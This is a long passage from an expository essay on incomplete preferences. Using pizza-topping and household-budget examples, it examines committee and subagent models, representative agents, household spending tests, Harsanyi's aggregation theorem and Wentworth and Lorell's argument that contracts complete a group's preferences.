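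Counting the possible patterns supports him. If we leave indifference aside, an agent can prefer either topping in a pair or have a gap between them. With three toppings there are 27 patterns, of which 25 have no cycle and 19 are transitive. With five there are 59,049, of which 29,281 have no cycle and only 4,231 are transitive. Transitivity is therefore already a substantial constraint with five options, and it becomes stronger as the number grows. But the constraint is on Nora's ranking, and once we know that her ranking is transitive, we learn nothing more about her from the fact that a committee can represent it.

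Wentworth also distinguished an agent's behaviour from its internal architecture. He argued that evolution might favour real subagents because a system made of them can change in many ways without starting to trade in circles, whereas a small change to a system built differently could easily make it do so. He therefore conjectured that committee-like behaviour generally will not evolve without a committee-like architecture.

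If true, the conjecture would make the subagents more than a way of describing preferences, but the theorem does not support it, and Wentworth offered no evidence from brains or evolved organisms. It also depends on the subagents keeping their vetoes as the system evolves. If they switched to majority voting, for example, they could produce a cycle like the one among the library sites.

Another reader worked through examples and concluded that the incompleteness comes entirely from requiring unanimity. The same subagents can produce very different preferences under another rule. Suppose we can compare the utilities of David's and John's subagents, and Nora scores each topping by the lower of the two. Cheese gets 0, mushroom and anchovy get 1, pepperoni gets 2 and sausage gets 4. Nora's ranking is now complete, although the subagents' utilities have not changed.

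Wentworth agreed that how the subagents interact matters most. He added that a system can behave like a unanimous committee without looking like one, and gave markets as an example. He suggested that in people, a subagent usually has a veto over decisions that directly affect what it cares about. He thought this fit how people respond when asked to trade away something they regard as sacred.

This version makes a psychological claim that could be false. To test it, we would need a way to identify the subagents without relying on the trades a person refuses. If we infer a new subagent from every refusal, the account will fit whatever she does.

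Some of the behaviour that suggests a committee also has simpler explanations. Suppose Nora has a single utility function that assigns 0 to cheese, 4 to mushroom, 5 to anchovy, 6 to pepperoni and 8 to sausage, and she dislikes changing her order, so she does it only for a gain of more than 1.5. She will swap mushroom for pepperoni, a gain of 2, but not mushroom for anchovy or anchovy for pepperoni, which are each a gain of 1. She will accept the same single swaps as John and David do under the veto rule. We could distinguish her from the committee by letting her choose when she has no pizza yet. She would then take pepperoni over anchovy every time, whereas the committee's preferences permit either.

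A real gap does not require a committee either. *On the Representation of Incomplete Preferences over Risky Alternatives* (Manzini and Mariotti, 2008) uses intervals of utility, instead of single numbers, to represent incomplete preferences over lotteries. We can do something similar for Nora's toppings by giving cheese 0, mushroom 4, pepperoni 6, sausage 8, and anchovy the range from 3 to 7. She prefers one topping to another when its number or range lies entirely above the other's. Anchovy's range includes the numbers for mushroom and pepperoni, which gives the two gaps. On this description, Nora is one evaluator with only a rough idea of how much she likes anchovy.

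Intervals cannot replace committees in every case. For the traveller with four options, the interval for New York via Washington would have to lie entirely above the one for Boston via Washington, and the interval for Boston via Philadelphia entirely above the one for New York via Philadelphia. The preferred option on at least one route would then lie entirely above the less preferred option on the other, giving him a preference that he does not have.

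Economists who use expected multi-utility do not generally claim to have found subagents. Hara, Ok and Riella (2015), in *Coalitional Expected Multi-Utility Theory*, write that it is "as if" a person has several rational selves. Leonetti describes someone unsure about her future tastes or attitudes to risk, and a car buyer weighing price, fuel efficiency, safety and style. The same formula applies to a government that ranks policies by whether they benefit some citizens and harm none. The utility functions belong to separate people only in this last case.

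We can still use a committee representation to prove results about a single agent that depend only on its preferences. For example, an agent that follows the veto rule can never trade its way to something it ranks below its starting point, because no trade, and therefore no series of trades, lowers any subagent's utility. This is true even if the subagents are only a mathematical device. Wentworth and Lorell later argued that subagents could gain by making deals that fill the gaps in the agent's preferences, but that conclusion applies to Nora only if she has parts that can make and keep promises.

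### Rankings that need coalitions

A unanimous committee cannot represent an intransitive ranking, but a committee with a different structure sometimes can. Hara and colleagues consider preferences over lotteries that satisfy reflexivity and independence but need not be complete, transitive or continuous. They prove that we can represent any such preferences with a collection of coalitions, each of which is a set of utility functions:

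p ≽ q if and only if every coalition contains some u for which EUᵤ(p) ≥ EUᵤ(q).

The agent ranks p at least as high as q unless every member of some coalition strictly prefers q. If each coalition has only one member, every member has a veto and the model reduces to expected multi-utility.

The library trustees show how the choice of coalitions affects the ranking. The fourth trustee, who ranks the sites as Vera does, is Ivan.

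| Coalitions | Resulting rule | Always complete? | Always transitive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vera alone | follow Vera | yes | yes |
| Vera, Omar and Lena, each alone | unanimity | no | yes |
| every pair of those three | majority | yes | no |
| every pair of the four | at least three must agree | no | no |

The last row shows the committee of four that ranked A above B and B above C but left A and C unranked, because Vera and Ivan block C while Omar and Lena block A. Under Wentworth's definition, the chain from C through B to A would count as a preference for A over C, but this committee would refuse to exchange C for A.

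Hara and colleagues also show that preferences of this kind are complete exactly when we can choose the coalitions so that any two share a member. An agent can have a gap between p and q only if everyone in one coalition strictly prefers p and everyone in another strictly prefers q, which is impossible if the coalitions share a member. Any two pairs drawn from three trustees overlap, so majority voting among them leaves no gaps. With four trustees, Vera and Ivan can form one pair and Omar and Lena another, so a gap is possible.

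Hara, Ok and Riella (2019) recommend their approach especially for groups, because groups routinely violate transitivity. For a single person, the coalitions are even harder to identify than the subagents in a unanimous committee. The 2015 draft of their paper shows that we can always redescribe coalitions that block an option as coalitions that approve it. For example, if none of three trustees is indifferent, some pair unanimously supports A exactly when no pair unanimously opposes it. If a person's preferences followed this pattern, we could not tell from them whether her coalitions blocked or approved options, or whether she had any coalitions at all.

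## Markets and households that behave like no single chooser

An observer can often see what a market or household buys but not how its members divide the money. When that division changes, purchases can change even if prices and total spending stay the same. The group may then appear to the observer unable to rank its options.

### One budget and two purchases

Maya and Felix buy bread and wine in a market too large for them to affect prices. Maya always spends 80% of her wealth on bread, Felix always spends 20% of his, and both spend the rest on wine. They have 100 between them, and a unit of either good costs 1.

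| Maya's wealth | Felix's wealth | Maya's bread | Felix's bread | Total bread | Total wine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 20 | 64 | 4 | 68 | 32 |
| 20 | 80 | 16 | 16 | 32 | 68 |

The pair's budget, the prices and each person's tastes are the same in both rows, but the pair buys more than twice as much bread in the first.

A version of the small-improvement test shows that the pair doesn't behave like one person who is indifferent between the two baskets. Suppose bread costs 1.25 and wine still costs 1 when Maya is richer, and the prices are reversed when Felix is richer. The pair then buys 54.4 bread and 32 wine in the first case, and 32 bread and 54.4 wine in the second. Each time, the other basket would have cost only 94.4. An indifferent person would have bought it and spent the remaining 5.6 on more bread and wine.

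Both times, the pair turns down an improved version of the other basket, as a person with a preferential gap might. An observer who assumes complete preferences would find a contradiction, because each basket seems to rank above the other.

The pair's history can determine which row it is in. Suppose Maya and Felix each started with 50, and Maya bought shares in a shipping company while Felix bought shares in a mine. They might end up in the first row if shipping did well and the mine did badly, or in the second if the reverse happened. Their purchases are therefore path dependent, even though neither changes how they choose.

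### Splitting one visible state into several

Wentworth's main example of path dependence is financial markets, where the hidden variable is the distribution of wealth. He handles this case the same way he handles the traveller who ranked New York and Boston differently depending on his route. The visible state "100 to spend at prices of 1" becomes many states, one for each way to divide the 100 between the pair. Once we know which state the pair is in, we can predict its purchases without knowing its history.

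Wentworth then claims that a market cannot prefer one wealth distribution to another, because its members never spontaneously redistribute their wealth. Maya would veto a move from the first row to the second because she would lose 60, and Felix would veto the move back for the same reason, so they stay in whichever row they start in.

The pair also refuses to exchange one basket for the other. Let b and w be the amounts of bread and wine a person has. Maya will spend 80% of her wealth on bread at any prices if her utility is b^0.8 × w^0.2, and Felix will spend 20% of his if his utility is b^0.2 × w^0.8. In the first row, Maya has 64 bread and 16 wine, for a utility of about 48.5. If a stranger offered the pair 32 bread and 68 wine for everything they have, Maya would refuse, because her utility would be only about 37.2 even if Felix let her keep all of it. In the second row, Felix would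 refuse the opposite exchange for the same reason, and an extra loaf would not change either answer.

The pair would accept some other offers, but accepting one does not determine who benefits. Suppose that in the first row the stranger offers 10 wine for 5 bread, which makes the pair richer by 5 at market prices. If Maya keeps the gain, her wealth is 85 and Felix's is 20, and together they end up with 72 bread after trading at market prices. If Felix keeps it, her wealth is 80 and his is 25, and they end up with 69. In Wentworth's example, a market receives $5,000 for five shares. Any combination of shareholders could supply the shares, and they could divide the money in many ways. He concludes that a market's missing preferences lie between hidden states like these, and never between the total holdings that an outsider can see. This is true only if we hold the current hidden state fixed.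 An outsider who does not know how Maya and Felix have divided their wealth cannot say which basket they would keep.

The claim that members never redistribute wealth holds for Maya and Felix because each cares only about their own bread and wine. But real people give money to relatives, and traders may have signed contracts in advance that move wealth between them.

A reader of Wentworth's essay asked why a model should leave out internal variables just because they are hard to observe. Wentworth replied that whether a variable is internal does not depend on whether we can observe it. The distribution of wealth in a market is internal because the market cannot choose it by trading, even though we can observe much of it.

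If we split states so finely that every history gets its own, any behaviour becomes consistent. Suppose a man pays a dollar to exchange a mushroom pizza for pepperoni and another dollar to change back. If we call his last pizza "mushroom after two exchanges", he has not returned to the option he started with, so his trades no longer form a cycle. Splitting states is informative only when we can identify the hidden variable independently of the behaviour it explains. Wealth meets this condition, since we could look at Maya's and Felix's bank accounts.

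### A gap, path dependence or a missing detail

Whether the pair's preferences have a gap depends on which options we ask it to rank. If we ask whether it prefers 68 bread and 32 wine to 32 bread and 68 wine, we haven't fully described the options, because we have left out who gets what. Maya would gladly accept the basket with less bread if her share of the wealth also rose enough.

If we do specify who gets what, the pair has a real gap under the unanimity relation, because Maya prefers what she has in the first row and Felix prefers what he has in the second. Neither a free loaf nor more information would change either preference.

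Path dependence concerns how a group's members arrived at one division of wealth instead of the other. An observer who knows their current division can explain their purchases without knowing this history, but the gap between the two divisions remains.

Individuals have hidden states too. A woman who buys more bread when she is hungry may seem inconsistent to someone who knows only her budget. Once we take her hunger into account, we may find that she ranks every basket. The clarinettist who cannot rank law and music differs because she may still have no ranking after we have fully described both careers and her own circumstances.

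### When one utility function can describe a group

A representative agent is an imaginary consumer whose purchases match a group's total purchases. Wentworth uses the economists' phrase "nonexistence of a representative agent" for the fact that markets generally have no utility function, but the phrase covers several results with different conditions.

The strictest kind of representative agent represents a group however its members divide their wealth. Whether this is possible depends on each person's Engel curve, which shows how much of a good she buys at each level of income. Suppose Maya's curve for bread has a slope of 0.8 and Felix's has a slope of 0.2. Moving $60 from Maya to Felix lowers her spending on bread by $48 and raises his by $12, so the total falls by $36. The total would stay the same only if both spent the same share of an extra dollar on bread.

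The economist W. M. Gorman proved that total demand depends only on prices and total income if and only if consumers' Engel curves are straight lines with a common slope. Cherchye, Crawford and colleagues (2015), who describe his result, trace the earliest results on the question to Giovanni Antonelli in 1886.

Gorman's condition allows some differences in taste. Suppose bread and wine each cost 1. Maya always buys 10 loaves first and then divides the rest of her money equally between bread and wine, while Felix divides all of his equally. If Maya has 80 and Felix has 20, she buys 45 loaves and he buys 10. If they swap incomes, she buys 15 and he buys 40. The total is 55 both times, which is also what a single person with 100 and Maya's habits would buy. But real consumers differ in more ways than this, and Cherchye and colleagues call the circumstances in which a representative consumer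 exists very demanding.

A weaker kind of representative agent requires much less similarity between people, but it holds only for a given distribution of wealth. Constantinides (1982), in *Intertemporal Asset Pricing with Heterogeneous Consumers and without Demand Aggregation*, showed how to construct one when markets are complete, meaning that people can trade every good for delivery in every possible future circumstance. Jamilov (2023), in *Lecture 0*, sets out the steps:

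1. With complete markets and standard assumptions, trade leads to an efficient outcome, in which nobody can gain unless someone else loses.
2. We can therefore find a positive weight λᵢ for each person such that the outcome maximizes the weighted sum of everyone's utilities, λ₁U₁ + λ₂U₂ + … + λₘUₘ.
3. For any total amount of each good, z, define U(z) as the highest weighted sum that we can reach by dividing z among the people.
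4. Replace the people with one consumer who has the utility function U and owns everything that they owned. At the same prices, this consumer chooses the same totals.

We can carry out these steps for Maya and Felix. Take the logarithm of each person's utility, which does not change how they rank baskets. Maya's is then 0.8 ln b + 0.2 ln w, and Felix's is 0.2 ln b + 0.8 ln w. With these functions, the weights that reproduce their purchases are proportional to their wealth. In the first row, the weights are 0.8 and 0.2, and the coefficient on total bread is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. Up to an added constant, the representative agent's utility is

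U = 0.68 ln(total bread) + 0.32 ln(total wine).

This imaginary consumer spends 68% of its budget on bread, as the pair does. In the second row, the coefficients are swapped, and it spends 32%. The ranking of total baskets is complete for each distribution of wealth, but it changes when the distribution does. Jamilov accordingly warns that redistribution can matter even when a representative agent exists.

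A change in prices can also redistribute wealth. If Maya's 80 is all in bread and Felix's 20 is all in wine, doubling the price of bread raises her wealth to 160 and leaves his at 20. They now spend 132 of their 180 on bread, or about 73%, so a representative agent that always spends 68% on bread no longer describes them.

In the 1970s, Hugo Sonnenschein, Rolf Mantel and Gérard Debreu showed how little we can infer about a market from the rationality of its members. According to *What a Difference a Sum (∑) Makes* (2012), their theorems grew out of earlier work on when a utility function can explain one person's demand, and addressed the same question for a whole market. The earlier work came to be regarded as a success, but the results for markets were largely negative. Roughly, almost any continuous pattern of market demand is possible even if everyone maximizes a utility function, as long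 as the value of what people want to buy equals the value of what they want to sell, and only relative prices matter. Jackson and Yariv (2018), in *The Non-Existence of Representative Agents*, note that a market can therefore violate the weak axiom of revealed preference although each of its members satisfies it. The rationality of its members thus doesn't guarantee that a market behaves like a rational consumer, though a particular market may.

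Jackson and Yariv themselves ask whether a representative agent can have the same type of utility function as the people it represents. In one of their examples, everyone receives the same reward x, and each person has constant relative risk aversion, which means that their attitude to gambling a given percentage of the reward does not depend on its size. Suppose one person's coefficient of relative risk aversion is 0.2, another's is 0.8, and we give their utilities equal weight. The coefficient for the sum is then

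(0.2 × x^−0.2 + 0.8 × x^−0.8) / (x^−0.2 + x^−0.8).

It is 0.5 when x is 1 and about 0.24 when x is 100, so it is not constant. Jackson and Yariv prove that when each person has a separate allocation, a representative agent of the same type exists only if utility is linear in the goods. An economist who gives an imaginary consumer the preferences of a typical person may therefore predict a group's behaviour badly. The sum of the two utilities is still a utility function that ranks every reward and every gamble, so this result does not imply incomplete preferences.

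### Groups that share risks

Investors often have to decide together whether to take a risk and how to divide the result. In *The Impact of Risk Sharing on Efficient Decision*, Pratt and Zeckhauser (1989) ask whether three oil companies that might buy a lease together must agree on how to divide the costs and revenues before deciding whether to buy it. They assume that all members are risk-averse and agree on the probabilities, and that the group acts only with unanimous consent.

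The companies can decide first and divide later if each company's risk tolerance is a linear function of its wealth w, bw + aᵢ, with the same slope b for all of them. Risk tolerance is −u′(w)/u″(w), where u is the company's utility for wealth, and a higher figure means that the company will accept more risk. Economists call utility functions with linear risk tolerance HARA, for hyperbolic absolute risk aversion. Under this condition, the group acts like a single investor whose risk tolerance has slope b and whose constant is the sum of the companies' constants. As in Gorman's condition, the lines may differ in level but not in slope.

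Suppose b is zero, one partner's risk tolerance is $10,000, and the other's is $30,000. They can buy into a venture that is equally likely to gain $30,000 or lose $15,000. The first partner would pay about $8,200 to avoid taking the venture alone, and the second would pay about $250. Together they act like one investor with a risk tolerance of $40,000, to whom the venture is worth about $1,500. If the first partner takes a quarter of it and the second the rest, both are better off.

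Pratt and Zeckhauser prove that for every other kind of group, the better of two ventures can depend on how the members would divide them. This can happen from almost any starting distribution of wealth. Such a group will also sometimes accept a gamble between two ventures even though it would refuse either one alone. If the members also disagree about probabilities, the group avoids these problems only if every member's risk tolerance is constant, as in the example of the two partners.

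Pratt and Zeckhauser illustrate the gamble with a couple planning a holiday. One spouse wants to play tennis in the Bahamas, the other wants to shop in Paris, and each would rather stay at home than go on the other's trip. Suppose each spouse gains 3 from their preferred trip and loses 1 from the other, compared with staying at home. Each would veto the other's trip, but they agree to toss a coin between the two because it gives both of them an expected gain of 1.

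Pratt and Zeckhauser say that such behaviour violates the axiom of independence. They are right if refusing a trip means that the couple prefers to stay at home, because if home ranks above both the Bahamas and Paris, independence requires it to rank above a coin toss between them too. But for each trip, one spouse prefers it to staying at home, so the unanimity relation leaves that trip and home unranked, and on this reading there is no violation. In the pizza example, the toss between anchovy and pepperoni likewise ranked above mushroom, although anchovy alone did not. The couple's preferences have real gaps, and the veto rule makes these gaps look like a preference for staying at home.

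The theorem shows that such cases exist for almost every group, but not that they are common. Pratt and Zeckhauser acknowledge that people's actual preferences, or the procedures groups use, may make strange choices rare.

### Testing households' spending

Economists have long applied the theory of individual demand to whole households. Browning and Chiappori (1998) tested this practice in *Efficient Intra-Household Allocations*, using a series of Canadian household spending surveys to compare couples with people who lived alone.

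Their main test concerns how the price of one good affects purchases of another. Let xᵢ be the amount of good i that a household buys, pⱼ the price of good j, and m the household's total spending. The Slutsky matrix has the entries

Sᵢⱼ = ∂xᵢ/∂pⱼ + xⱼ ∂xᵢ/∂m.

The first term is the effect of a small rise in the price of good j on purchases of good i. The second adds the effect of giving the household enough money to make up for the higher price. If the household maximizes one utility function, the matrix is symmetric, so Sᵢⱼ = Sⱼᵢ. For example, if a compensated one-cent rise in the price of wine leads a person to buy a hundredth of a loaf more bread, a compensated one-cent rise in the price of bread leads her to buy a hundredth of a bottle more wine.

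Symmetry holds because each entry Sᵢⱼ is a second derivative of the lowest cost at which the household can reach a given level of utility. The derivative of that cost with respect to the price of good i is the amount of good i that the household buys, and the derivative of that amount with respect to the price of good j is Sᵢⱼ. The order of the two derivatives doesn't matter, so Sᵢⱼ = Sⱼᵢ.

Browning and Chiappori rejected symmetry for couples but not for people living alone. They also rejected income pooling, the hypothesis that a couple's purchases depend only on its total income, regardless of which partner received it.

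They then tested a weaker theory, on which a couple may make decisions in any way that leads to an efficient outcome. Such a couple acts as if it maximized

μU₁ + (1 − μ)U₂,

where U₁ and U₂ are the partners' utilities and μ is the weight on the first partner's. The weight can depend on prices and on who earns what. If μ never changed, the couple would have one utility function, and its Slutsky matrix would be symmetric. When a change in prices also changes μ, it adds a term aᵢcⱼ to each entry, where aᵢ is the effect of μ on purchases of good i and cⱼ is the effect of a compensated rise in the price of good j on μ. The Slutsky matrix of an efficient couple is therefore a symmetric matrix plus a matrix of this simple form, which has rank one. With fewer than five goods, every household meets this condition automatically, so the test requires fairly detailed spending data.

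Browning and Chiappori did not reject any of the restrictions for efficient households in the couples' spending data. This is weaker evidence for efficiency than the rejection of symmetry is against a single utility function, because a test can miss a real departure from a theory. For the same reason, the test's failure to reject symmetry for people living alone is weaker evidence that a single utility function describes their spending.

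*Income and Outcomes* (Browning, Bourguignon and colleagues, 1994), an earlier analysis of Canadian couples without children, found that spending on each partner depended on the partners' relative incomes and ages, and on the couple's lifetime wealth. This is the kind of hidden variable that Maya and Felix illustrate, except that here the partners' incomes may affect their influence over joint decisions as well as their separate budgets. The analysis assumed, without testing, that couples are efficient.

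Later work made it possible to test efficiency with surveys that contain no price variation. *Efficient Intra-household Allocations and Distribution Factors* (Bourguignon, Browning and Chiappori, 2006) studies variables that affect a household's decisions without changing what its members want or how much they can spend, such as each partner's share of the income and local divorce laws. In an efficient couple, these variables can affect purchases only through μ, so their effects must be proportional across goods. Suppose a change in income shares raises spending on clothes by $40 and lowers spending on restaurants by $20. Then a change in divorce law that raises spending on clothes by $20 must lower spending on restaurants by $10. A different pattern would be evidence against efficiency.

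Some households appear inefficient. The economist Christopher Udry found that families in Burkina Faso farmed plots less intensively when a woman cultivated them, even after he allowed for other differences between plots. These families could probably have grown more by moving some labour or fertilizer to the women's plots. If so, this would count against any theory that assumes family members always find the deals that benefit them all.

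A household can fail the test for a single utility function even if its ranking has no gaps. Suppose a couple follows the wife's ranking when she earns more and the husband's when he does. The couple always ranks every pair of options, but its ranking changes with who earns more. The same total income can therefore lead to different purchases, which means the couple does not pool its income.

A household can also pass the test with incomplete preferences. Suppose two partners each have a veto and disagree about many ways of dividing their money, but agreed long ago to weigh their interests equally when they shop. Their purchases then fit a single utility function, and survey data would not reveal that the unanimity relation still leaves many divisions unranked. For the same reason, the results for people living alone are not evidence that individuals have complete preferences. A woman can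 buy groceries as if she maximized a utility function and still be unable to rank a career in law against one in music.

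## Whether members gain by agreeing on a complete group ranking

John and David leave two pairs of toppings unranked because each of them can veto a trade. They could instead give up their vetoes and agree on a complete ranking. In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi proved the form such a ranking must take if it respects the members' unanimous preferences, but he did not show that the members would want one.

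### Harsanyi's theorem

Suppose that every member of a group ranks lotteries by expected utility, and that the group does too. Suppose also that the group respects unanimity, so that if every member regards one lottery as at least as good as another, the group agrees. Harsanyi's theorem, which Danan, Gajdos and Tallon (2015) restate in *Harsanyi’s Aggregation Theorem with Incomplete Preferences*, is that the group's utility function must then be a weighted sum of the members' functions:

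U = θ₁u₁ + θ₂u₂ + … + θₙuₙ + γ.

No weight θᵢ is negative, and the constant γ makes no difference to the ranking.

The reason is geometric, as it was for expected multi-utility. If U is not a weighted sum of the members' functions, some shift of probability between outcomes lowers the group's expected utility without lowering any member's. For example, if John and David adopted the utilities of Nora's evenly spaced subagent, they would choose a coin toss between pepperoni and cheese over mushroom, although John prefers mushroom and David is indifferent between mushroom and the coin toss.

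If David's weight is w and John's is 1 − w, mushroom scores 2 − w, anchovy 1 + 2w and pepperoni 3 − w. The group prefers anchovy to mushroom when w is above 1/3, and pepperoni to anchovy when w is below 2/3. It prefers pepperoni to mushroom whatever the weight.

The theorem does not determine the weights and even allows a weight of zero, so a group that follows only David satisfies it. It also does not conflict with Arrow's theorem, because Harsanyi considered only one set of members' preferences and used the members' attitudes to lotteries, which carry information about how strong those preferences are. As Danan points out, the theorem allows the weights to change arbitrarily when the members' preferences change.

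### What remains without completeness

Danan, Gajdos and Tallon kept Harsanyi's other assumptions but allowed the group's ranking to be incomplete. If the members' rankings are complete, the group has a set of weightings instead of a single weighting. It ranks one lottery at least as high as another only when the first scores at least as high under every weighting in the set. The next table shows what different sets imply for John and David.

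| David's weight | Ranking of the three middle toppings | Gaps among them |
|---|---|---|
| anything from 0 to 1 | pepperoni above mushroom | anchovy against both others |
| 0.5 to 0.8 | pepperoni and anchovy above mushroom | anchovy against pepperoni |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom | none |
| exactly 0.5 | pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom | none |

When the set contains every possible weighting, the group's ranking is just the unanimity relation. A smaller set leaves fewer gaps in the ranking. In the third row, the pair can rank every topping but not every lottery. For example, it cannot rank anchovy against a coin toss between pepperoni and mushroom, because the toss is better if David's weight is 0.4 and worse if it is 0.6. In the last row, the pair is indifferent between anchovy and the toss.

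If the members' preferences are also incomplete, each of the group's utility functions must be a weighted sum of one function from each member's set of utility functions. The group can then be more decisive than its members. For example, if John and David both hesitated between the same two utility functions, the group could adopt one and ignore the other.

Kurata and Nakamura (2026), in *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk*, propose a condition that rules this out. The group should not regard one lottery as at least as good as another if no member does. They prove that under this condition, if everyone agrees about at least one pair of outcomes, the group must represent every combination of the members' utility functions by some weighted sum. A group whose members all hesitate between the same two functions must therefore keep both. The condition does not require gaps in the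 group's ranking when each member has a single utility function, as John and David do.

*Aggregation for general populations without continuity or completeness* extends Harsanyi's conclusion to infinite populations and to preferences that may be incomplete or discontinuous. The conclusion holds almost unchanged if utilities are vectors instead of single numbers.

The unanimity relation fully respects unanimity even though it has gaps, so respecting unanimity gives a group no reason to complete its ranking. A reason would have to come from any harm the gaps do to members.

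### The contract between John and David

Wentworth originally thought that a group with vetoes doesn't necessarily waste anything. Nate Soares, another AI safety researcher, persuaded him that he had considered only direct trades and forgotten that members can make contracts with each other. Wentworth and Lorell set out the resulting argument in 2023.

Suppose John and David will hold a mushroom pizza with probability 1/4 and an anchovy pizza with probability 3/4. They will then get one offer, which is anchovy in exchange for mushroom if they hold mushroom, or pepperoni in exchange for anchovy if they hold anchovy. Under the veto rule they would refuse either offer, since John prefers mushroom to anchovy and David prefers anchovy to pepperoni. Before they know which pizza they will hold, they consider giving up some of their vetoes.

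| Agreement | Mushroom | Anchovy | Pepperoni | David expects | John expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both keep their vetoes | 1/4 | 3/4 | 0 | 2.5 | 1.25 |
| Only John yields | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Only David yields | 1/4 | 0 | 3/4 | 1.75 | 2.75 |
| Both always yield | 0 | 1/4 | 3/4 | 2.25 | 2.5 |
| John always yields, David one time in three | 0 | 3/4 | 1/4 | 2.75 | 1.5 |

If both always yield, they have completed their ranking, with pepperoni above anchovy and anchovy above mushroom. But this leaves David worse off, because they will usually hold anchovy and he will usually be the one who has to yield. None of the agreements without a random element leaves both men better off than keeping their vetoes.

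In the last row, a random draw decides whether David gives up his veto, and each man gains 0.25. The pair gets anchovy as often as before, and pepperoni instead of mushroom in the remaining quarter of cases. Since both men prefer pepperoni to mushroom, both gain, however strong their preferences are. They do not need to compare their utilities or even report them truthfully, as long as they agree on the order of the toppings and the probabilities.

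Many other contracts would also help them both. Let m be the probability that the pair exchanges mushroom for anchovy, and a the probability that it exchanges anchovy for pepperoni. Compared with keeping both vetoes, David gains 2m − a and John gains 2a − m, so both gain when a is between m/2 and 2m. If John always yields, m is 1/4, and both gain if David yields with a probability between 1/6 and 2/3.

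### The general claim

Wentworth and Lorell's claim covers any system that has finitely many possible states and moves to a new state only if it prefers it. Suppose the system is strongly incomplete, because it prefers B to A but has no preference between either of them and C. The system can then improve its prospects as follows:

1. With some probability, add a preference for C over A. This makes C more frequent.
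2. With some other probability, add a preference for B over C. This makes C less frequent.
3. Set both probabilities to 1. If C is now less frequent than it was originally, lower the second probability until its original frequency returns. If C is more frequent, lower the first one instead.
4. The frequency of C is now unchanged, and some of the probability of A has moved to B.

In the pizza example, A is mushroom, B is pepperoni and C is anchovy. Setting both probabilities to 1 cuts the frequency of anchovy from 3/4 to 1/4, so we lower the probability that David yields until it reaches 1/3.

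As long as any strong incompleteness remains, the members could gain from another contract of this kind. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that only preferences without strong incompleteness are stable, and that a utility function can represent all such preferences. Suppose a system without strong incompleteness has no preference between X and Y, or between Y and Z. Then it has no preference between X and Z either, since preferring one to the other would be a case of strong incompleteness. We can therefore sort the options into classes with no preferences inside a class. Any two classes are ranked the same way whichever options we compare from them, so we can number the classes from worst to best.

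The procedure can affect other states, because a system that reaches B instead of A may receive different offers later. It also works only if both trades are possible. If John and David never hold mushroom, John has nothing to concede, and David has no reason to let the pair exchange anchovy for pepperoni.

Wentworth and Lorell also titled their essay "Complete Markets Have Complete Preferences". The comparison to complete markets fits because Constantinides's representative agent also depends on people being able to make contracts for every possible circumstance. In both cases, the contracts lead to an outcome that maximizes some weighted sum of the members' utilities.

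The argument assumes that members agree on the probabilities and can make binding commitments, randomize, and reach a deal without much difficulty. The original setup also assumes that they cast their vetoes without looking ahead. Some of these assumptions matter more than others.

### Whether the contract completes the ranking

David keeps his veto after the random draw two times out of three. When he does, the pair ranks both anchovy and pepperoni above mushroom but will not trade either one for the other. Wentworth and Lorell still regard the pair as a utility maximizer, because we can assign anchovy and pepperoni the same utility.

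However, the pair still has a gap in its preferences by the small-improvement test. If pepperoni came with a side dish worth 0.1 to each man, an indifferent pair would accept it, but David would still veto it because he would get 2.1 instead of 3.

A defender of the argument can reply that pepperoni with the side dish is then another possible state, so the pair is strongly incomplete again. John could agree to let the pair exchange plain pepperoni for anchovy, and David could agree to let it exchange anchovy for pepperoni with the side dish. If the two trades happened equally often, both men would gain. This reply works if the pair expects such offers. If nobody will ever offer the members the improvement needed to reveal a gap in their ranking, they have no incentive to close that gap.

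### Missing a sure gain

A reader of the essay objected that under a random contract, the members can still miss gains that both could have had for certain. Suppose the pair holds mushroom and is offered first anchovy and then pepperoni. Under the contract, John lets them take the anchovy, but David lets them take the pepperoni only one time in three. Two times out of three they keep the anchovy, although they could have traded mushroom for pepperoni, which both prefer to mushroom.

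The reply to this objection was that the argument requires only that whenever preferences are strongly incomplete, some contract is better for every member. That contract need not be the best one available. This is enough to show that members who can make contracts are mistaken to keep both vetoes, but it does not show what they should do instead.

John and David could, for instance, make David's concession depend on how they got their anchovy pizza. David must let them trade it for pepperoni if they got it in exchange for mushroom, but he keeps his veto if they started with anchovy. Suppose they start with mushroom a quarter of the time, as before, but now always receive both offers in order. They then end up with pepperoni if they started with mushroom and keep their anchovy otherwise, so David expects 2.75 and John 1.5. Both expect the same as under the random contract with one offer,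 but neither ever ends up with a pizza he likes less than the one he started with.

This agreement needs no random draw. It captures the gain through path dependence, meaning that the pair treats the same anchovy pizza differently depending on its history. David wants anchovy and John wants pepperoni, so both men care how a tie between the two is broken. A utility function that assigned the two pizzas equal numbers and let history break the tie would leave this out.

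### Keeping the agreement

The random contract asks a man to make a sacrifice when he has nothing more to gain from it. Compared with keeping both vetoes, it has three possible results:

| What happens | Probability | Change for David | Change for John |
|---|---|---|---|
| They exchange mushroom for anchovy | 1/4 | +2 | −1 |
| They exchange anchovy for pepperoni | 1/4 | −1 | +2 |
| They keep their anchovy | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |

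Only one man has to give way, and the other will not have to do so later. John would be better off breaking his promise if they hold mushroom, and David would be better off breaking his if they hold anchovy and he has lost the draw. When each expects the other to break his promise, neither has a reason to sign.

A court-enforced contract would solve the problem, and repetition might too. Suppose they order a pizza every week, and the deal ends if anyone breaks it. Each man expects to gain 0.25 a week from the deal, so keeping a promise that leaves him worse off by 1 now is worthwhile if he expects more than four further orders and cares about them as much as this one. But repetition helps less with large, rare decisions, such as a couple's choice of which city to live in.

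John and David can do better still with side payments. Suppose each values a dollar as much as one unit of utility. If they are offered anchovy for mushroom, David gains 2 and John loses 1, so David can pay John $1.50 to agree. If they are offered pepperoni for anchovy, John can pay David $1.50. Each man gains 0.5 from either trade. They need no random draw or earlier promise, and they need not agree on the probabilities. They also act as if they ranked toppings by the sum of their utilities, which is 5 for pepperoni, 4 for anchovy and 3 for mushroom.

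Wentworth and Lorell's contract therefore matters most when members cannot compensate each other at the time of the trade. In those cases, members may also find it hard to enforce a promise.

### The cost of reaching a deal

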